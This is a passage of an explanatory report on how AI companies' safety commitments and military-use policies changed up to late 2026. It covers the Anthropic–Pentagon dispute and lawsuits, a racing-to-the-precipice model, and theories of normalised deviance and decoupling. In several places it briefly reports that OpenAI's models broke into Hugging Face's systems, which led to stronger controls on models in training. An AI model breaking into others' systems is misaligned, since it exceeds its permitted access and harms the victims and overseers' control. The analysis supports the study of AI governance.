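| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but no general ban on military use |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage | An exception for US agencies and contractors working on defence and national security |
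| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", with no list of forbidden applications |

OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, but most military work doesn't directly involve weapons. The new wording would let an air force use ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries to a base, which the old wording prohibited. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency.

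Meta's ban had always been weak because the company could not see what people did with Llama once they had downloaded it. Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta called this unauthorised but had no way to stop it. The ban therefore mostly restrained companies that cared about the licence, such as American defence contractors.

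Google abandoned its ban, while OpenAI and Meta only weakened theirs. Google removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). The replacement text includes language on human oversight, quoted in the Jersey Evening Post (2025). An outsider could have shown that a contract to build a weapon broke the old rule, but almost any contract could satisfy the new one.

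### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

Anthropic never refused military work, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

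DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. If an agency had a model combine such records into a profile of everyone in a city, it would violate Anthropic's terms but would probably be allowed under terms permitting "all lawful uses". The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court, describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI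 to it.

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day and offered to help make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. This limit could therefore disappear as models improve, while his objection to surveillance gets stronger.

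The Pentagon's objection was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic has said it never wanted a role in operational decisions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, granting exceptions by telephone would have given Anthropic a say in particular operations. A commander could reasonably dislike that, even though a ban with no exceptions would have been stricter.

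### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

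The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

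Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. She also noted that the government first said it feared Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, but later said it feared the company might secretly tamper with a future version. She stressed, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

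The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk.

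On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Going into December, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems, but Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott.

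### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic kept both limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, including a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. It had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but the work ran late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The article cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. A week later, Palantir's technology chief said that the change had had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had used Claude in its own military platform and had strong reason to reassure its customers, and the delay suggests that replacing Claude took some effort.

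The dispute also worried customers outside the military. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This forecast came from a party to the case, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the harm.

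Other parts of the government remained interested. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Claude Mythos in the spring. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

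### Claude and military strikes

Other critics objected that Anthropic was already deeply involved in war. The Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Claude also sorted and analysed intelligence in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shares its name with the programme Google's staff had protested against. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages on the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told him that the terms involved the companies' engineers in building systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

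There is less evidence about particular strikes. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon was still phasing out Claude at the time, so Claude may well have been among those tools, but the confirmation does not establish that it was.

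Anthropic says such uses never broke its rules. Amodei wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", and he listed operational planning among Claude's ordinary military uses. The Pentagon had complained that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object.

This answer is consistent, but it shows how little the weapons limit covers. Claude could sort the intelligence behind a strike, and perhaps suggest targets, as long as people took part in the decision. An officer who approved a hundred suggestions an hour might satisfy the wording while exercising very little judgement.

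### Should democracies have the best systems?

Google defended its change by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development". Amodei makes the same case more strongly, calling the use of AI to defend democracies a matter of "existential importance". If authoritarian states will use AI in war anyway, a democratic company that refuses to help its own armed forces only weakens them. Anthropic can point to some sacrifice for this principle, since Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

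The argument justifies military work in general better than it justifies every military use of AI. A democracy can also use a powerful system against its own citizens, which is why Amodei, who accepts the argument, wanted a limit on domestic surveillance. Critics of Anthropic who oppose company limits on military use reply that elected governments should set such limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, said a supplier could decline the government's business but not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). He has a point about accountability, since Amodei is not an elected official. But Anthropic's veto was fairly weak, because the Pentagon could replace the company and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier.

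An article in Small Wars Journal calls Anthropic's virtue "selective" because the company restricts military uses while rapidly selling technology that it expects to destroy many civilian jobs. That may be fair criticism of Anthropic's moral standing, but it doesn't show whether the two limits are good ones.

### Why the broad bans fell

A broad ban excludes a company from nearly all defence work, while Anthropic's two limits left most of it open. That difference probably explains most of the pattern. The influence of the government's buying power is less clear in the early changes than in the later ones. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all changed their rules before the Pentagon awarded the $200 million contracts in July 2025, though they may have done so to prepare for such work. By 2026 the pressure was explicit. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised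 its concerns, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI as it removed Claude.

Rivalry with China gave the companies a respectable reason to change their limits on military use, and they may have sincerely believed it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic held the same view of the rivalry and kept its limits. The politics of the second Trump administration can't fully explain the changes either. Dawn's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) points out that Google changed its principles weeks after its chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. However, OpenAI and Meta had already changed theirs while Joe Biden was president.

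Staff protests led Google to make its pledge in 2018 but did not preserve it. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. That took some courage, but they were defending a competitor's limits, and their own employers kept supplying the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and said it included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because many of the contract documents Biddle obtained are heavily redacted. If OpenAI's protections are weaker than the terms Anthropic refused to give up, Anthropic's refusal had more effect on which company supplied the military than on what the military could do.

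## Which pressures explain the outcomes

No single pressure explains what happened to all these practices. Competition explains fairly well what happened to the practices that delay a release, most of which weakened. It doesn't explain why companies stopped reporting energy use, since reporting it takes little time, or why OpenAI and Anthropic added expensive controls in 2026, when they were competing hard. The table compares the practices on features that might have affected how long they lasted. In the table, "punishment" means more than criticism, and several entries are judgements.

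| Practice | Delays release? | Who pays | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release by model size | Yes, by months | The company, in sales and lead | Anyone | No one | Replaced |
| Trusted access | Only for risky functions | The company, and legitimate users left out | Mostly the company | The US government, in practice | Revived |
| Outside testing before release | Yes, by days or weeks | The company and the testers | The testers | The EU, for models it covers | Weakened in length, with deeper access |
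| Publishing a card | Hardly | The company, in staff time | Anyone | California | Persisted, with lapses |
| Reporting bias and energy use | Hardly | The company, in staff time and embarrassment | Researchers who compare many cards | Almost no one | Weakened |
| Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment | Yes, with no time limit | Anthropic, to its rivals' benefit | Staff, and outsiders in part | No one before 2026, then perhaps California | Abandoned |
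| Filters against bioweapons | Little, once built | The company and some scientists | Anyone who finds a jailbreak | California, if the framework promises them | Persisted |
| Dedicated safety teams | Only if they have authority | The company | Staff | No one | Mostly replaced at OpenAI, persisted at Google DeepMind |
| Controls on models in training | Yes, when they stop a run | The company, in computing power | Staff | California, if the framework promises them | Persisted and grew |
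| Protection for staff who speak up | No | The company, in embarrassment | The employee | Courts and California | Persisted and grew at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Broad bans on military use | No | The company, in lost contracts | The public, if a contract is known | No one | Abandoned by Google, weakened by OpenAI and Meta |
| Anthropic's two military limits | No | Anthropic, in lost contracts | Almost only the customer | Anthropic, under the contract | Persisted |

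Staged release, outside testing and the pause commitment could all delay a launch, and all three weakened. But companies also dropped the broad military bans, which delayed nothing, probably because the bans lost them contracts. Controls on models in training stopped work, sometimes for weeks, yet companies expanded them.

### Four theories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

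Two other quantities matter. Capability varies at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they settle on:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

If two teams start with a safety level of 0.8, and µ and *e* both equal 1, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. It also accepts 0.01 more risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. Five teams would go down to 0.2, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose from a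 riskier victory. The chance of disaster would then be 80% instead of 50%. If the two teams halved their enmity, they would take full precautions.

The model predicts that practices which slow a company down will weaken as rivals multiply or become more hostile. Less obviously, it also predicts that the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67% if the two teams in the example knew each other's capabilities. AI companies share this kind of information when they publish test scores, which they do at nearly every launch. However, the model has only one race and one winner. Real companies release AI systems repeatedly and can lose customers after a bad launch, so the pressure on them is probably weaker than in the model.

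The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people no longer treated it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she had expected to find managers breaking rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedure.

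Vaughan's *System Effects* also describes structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even though nobody conceals anything. NASA's senior reviewers depended on project engineers for their information, so they approved what the engineers had already come to accept. Her theory predicts that safety will decline in small steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them.

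Decoupling has a different cause. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because meeting society's expectations brings legitimacy and resources. When these structures get in the way of efficient work, organisations keep them for display, let actual practice vary and avoid close inspection. Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the results, as with AI safety. Policies would then look alike across companies while practice differed. Formal promises can still be useful, because staff can use them to demand real changes, a possibility that *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) discusses.

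Finally, companies may imitate each other. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, describe three processes that make organisations more alike: they respond to the same governments and funders (coercive), copy each other when they are unsure what to do (mimetic), and hire people with the same professional standards (normative). AI companies that answer to the same audiences should therefore adopt and drop practices at about the same time. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Williams and Freund say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. But any of the three processes could produce this similarity, and many of these companies had also promised at Seoul to publish a framework, so copying is only part of the explanation.

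### Competition

Anthropic kept its bioweapons filters, which it could build without missing a launch, but dropped its promise to pause, which could have made it fall behind the other leading companies. It faced the same rivals in both cases, and a general loss of interest in safety would probably have affected both practices, so competitive pressure seems the better explanation. That pressure would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which present themselves quite differently, both gave outside testers only days with some models.

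The best evidence against competition as the explanation comes from 2026, when the leading companies were only months apart. OpenAI halted training twice, and both companies held back their models' most dangerous abilities. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

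The accord is consistent with the race model, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would alone. OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain, because it stopped while its rivals were free to continue. A company whose models break into other people's systems may fear losing customers or its freedom to operate, and the race model leaves out those risks. The accord is still weak evidence, because its moral obligation carries no penalty and the companies have yet to show what the auditors will be able to see.

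### Money

Money and competition are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses sales. One way to try is to compare companies by wealth, and richer ones don't seem to do better, at least in their written safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues scored the governance sections of these frameworks, Anthropic got 49% and OpenAI 35%, while Microsoft got 25% and Amazon 21%, despite their size and long experience of corporate governance. The researchers suggest that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to explain themselves.

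Anthropic's finances also make a simple shortage of money an unlikely explanation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026. It also had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so little of that cash was spare, but it could have paid for longer tests or more safety staff. Its main worry seems to be falling behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could speed up AI development.

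Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the case for money as the explanation. It argues that a promise to slow down only if every rival does so is "a pledge that never has to be kept". But we can call any promise affordable once a company has kept it, so a fair test needs an estimate of the cost beforehand. When Anthropic refused to relax its military limits, it knew that refusing could cost it the Pentagon's business and perhaps much more. The refusal may have attracted other customers and staff, but that benefit was much less certain than the contract it lost. Money better explains the decisions of Google, OpenAI and Meta, which loosened their bans before the large Pentagon contracts arrived.

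### Law

Two events in June 2026 suggest that laws are more effective when they threaten a company's sales and violations are easy to notice. After the Commerce Department's export-control order, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer. That same month, xAI revised its safety framework, and Zhu found no published justification, although SB 53 was in force. The order threatened the sale of a product, and Anthropic could not have ignored it unnoticed. SB 53's penalties are modest, and someone first has to establish that xAI's changes fell under the law. The comparison is only suggestive because it involves different companies and very different rules.

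SB 53 seems to keep companies publishing safety documents. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, whereas some cards in 2025 had arrived weeks late. But the law requires less of the practices those documents describe. According to ZwillGen, it omits several provisions of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed: safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down completely and much larger penalties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions but does not verify that they comply. Outside audits are now a voluntary promise under the White House accord.

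According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, companies may also legally redact details from a framework for reasons such as trade secrets or security, if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

The law has also encouraged companies to write a second document for legal compliance. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance document, and Zhu found that its announcement never connected the two. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against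 the old texts.

Securities law makes companies disclose more, but the disclosure is meant for investors. Anthropic's filing warns them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus covering those risks. Anthropic covers some of them in its Risk Reports, so it is less secretive than the filing alone suggests. Still, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while ordinary users have no comparable claim over a vague safety report.

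### Public exposure

If companies respond mainly to exposure, we would expect them to keep whatever outsiders would quickly notice was gone. The history of the card fits this well, because the document survived while its less noticed sections shrank. OpenAI's quick reversal on its exit agreements also fits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) makes the related argument that documentation improves when others can credibly evaluate it.

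But several companies openly retreated on safety. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause commitment, Google deleted its weapons pledge from a public page, and xAI didn't answer questions about Grok 4's missing safety report. Exposure seems to work best when the remedy is easy, such as rewriting a severance agreement. A long pause is harder because a company might lose its lead.

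Companies also have some control over how much outsiders notice. Zhu used the changelogs of safety frameworks to compare decoupling and structural secrecy as explanations for what the changelogs leave out. If structural secrecy is the cause, the people writing a changelog don't know about every change, so they should miss strengthenings and weakenings about equally often. But under Zhu's strict rule, companies failed to announce a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of eight revisions, which fits decoupling better. About a third of all changes got only a vague mention, which Zhu thinks fits structural secrecy. Both processes may be at work, and neither requires anyone to have hidden a change on purpose.

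### Serious incidents

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest before-and-after case. The company monitored far more of its research afterwards and took the training of its most capable models offline.

The break-in strengthened the practice that had visibly failed. It did much less for other practices, such as the time outside testers get before a launch. Google and Meta also had incidents, but have disclosed far less about what they changed. Companies sometimes act without a scandal, as Anthropic did when it froze changes to its main training tasks in April, before any of this was public.

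NASA's history suggests that reforms made after an accident can fade. Vaughan explains that the official inquiry into the *Challenger* accident called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but never gave it that authority, and local safety staff still got their funding from the activities they were meant to oversee. Other improvements took effect but later eroded, partly because of political and budget decisions outside NASA. In 2003 the agency lost *Columbia* for organisational reasons similar to those behind the *Challenger* accident.

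OpenAI's new controls are only months old, so their present strength is weak evidence of how long they will last. The budget for monitoring and the independence of the staff who run it will probably be better predictors than the wording of the rules.

Vaughan also found that NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. OpenAI acted similarly in 2026, when it made only limited repairs after the warning signs in May and called a broad halt only after the break-in. Its leaders hadn't understood how serious the signs were, which is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

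### Thresholds that proved hard to measure

Ambiguous thresholds are a real problem, and Anthropic blamed them for part of its rewrite. Stelling and colleagues note that defining how much risk is tolerable, and then measuring it, may require methods that don't yet exist. But Anthropic has responded to similar uncertainty in different ways. When it couldn't rule out in 2025 that a model had crossed its bioweapons threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. When it had similar trouble in February 2026 with its threshold for replacing a junior researcher, it abolished the threshold later that month. Readiness and the work required explain the difference better than measurement does, because the safeguards for biology were ready, while the research threshold would have required a formal case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

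Measurement problems were probably not the main reason companies loosened their rules, because simpler rules were loosened too. Companies did remove numbers from thresholds, including Google DeepMind's example of a twofold acceleration in AI research. But in the same revision DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", according to Zhu. It also changed its wording on safety cases from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither change solves a measurement problem, because a company can easily check whether a named council has met or whether someone has updated a document.

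### Correction or retreat

Some of these changes may have improved bad rules. A company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with guesses from 2023, and a rule that produces rushed, useless tests doesn't protect anyone. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't lower any safeguard already in place, which counts in the company's favour, although that version did weaken promises about future models.

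Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, propose a way to tell whether companies that change their safety policies are learning or growing used to risk. The changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if they are growing used to risk. They also expect learning to refine or strengthen thresholds, and growing used to risk to make the language more permissive and entrench clauses about competitors. They concede that the evidence now public fits both explanations.

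Zhu found more weakenings than strengthenings, which looks more like normalisation, but Zhu recorded the direction of each change, not what prompted it. Timing may also be weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because leading companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. Safety findings also tend to coincide with launches, because companies test a model most intensively just before releasing it.

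A company would leave a better record if, before changing a rule, it published evidence that the rule was failing, through false alarms or missed dangers, and said what the rule would have required for the next model. It would then apply the old and new rules to the same past cases, so that outsiders could see whether the new one caught at least as much. Over several revisions, a company that was learning should also tighten some rules, even when that hurt its own interests.

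By this standard, OpenAI's extension of its safeguards to models in training looks like learning, because it followed a documented failure and made work slower and more expensive. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test every six months instead of every three is harder to classify. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is a good reason if the later tests were more thorough. Outsiders could check this only if they knew how much time and effort went into each round of tests before and after the change.

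### Few companies and overlapping causes

Most of the evidence comes from six developers, and a large share of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. With so few cases, the influence of one unusual chief executive can look like a general pattern. Public evidence also overrepresents practices that companies announced, since a practice that began and ended in private would leave little trace.

Events in 2026 came so close together that their effects often can't be separated. Within about five months, the government forced two models off the market, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the EU gained enforcement powers, six companies signed the accord and Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing. A company that became more careful that autumn had several reasons to do so. The order of events can rule out causes that came too late, but it can't show how much each earlier event contributed.

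Companies' own explanations are limited evidence of why they changed a safety practice. A company that drops a rule has an interest in calling the change a correction, and a company that calls for stricter rules may also have commercial reasons. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download erode their commercial advantage. The laboratories may still be right about the danger. Internal documents written before a decision would be better evidence of motive than the announcement that followed, but companies seldom publish them.
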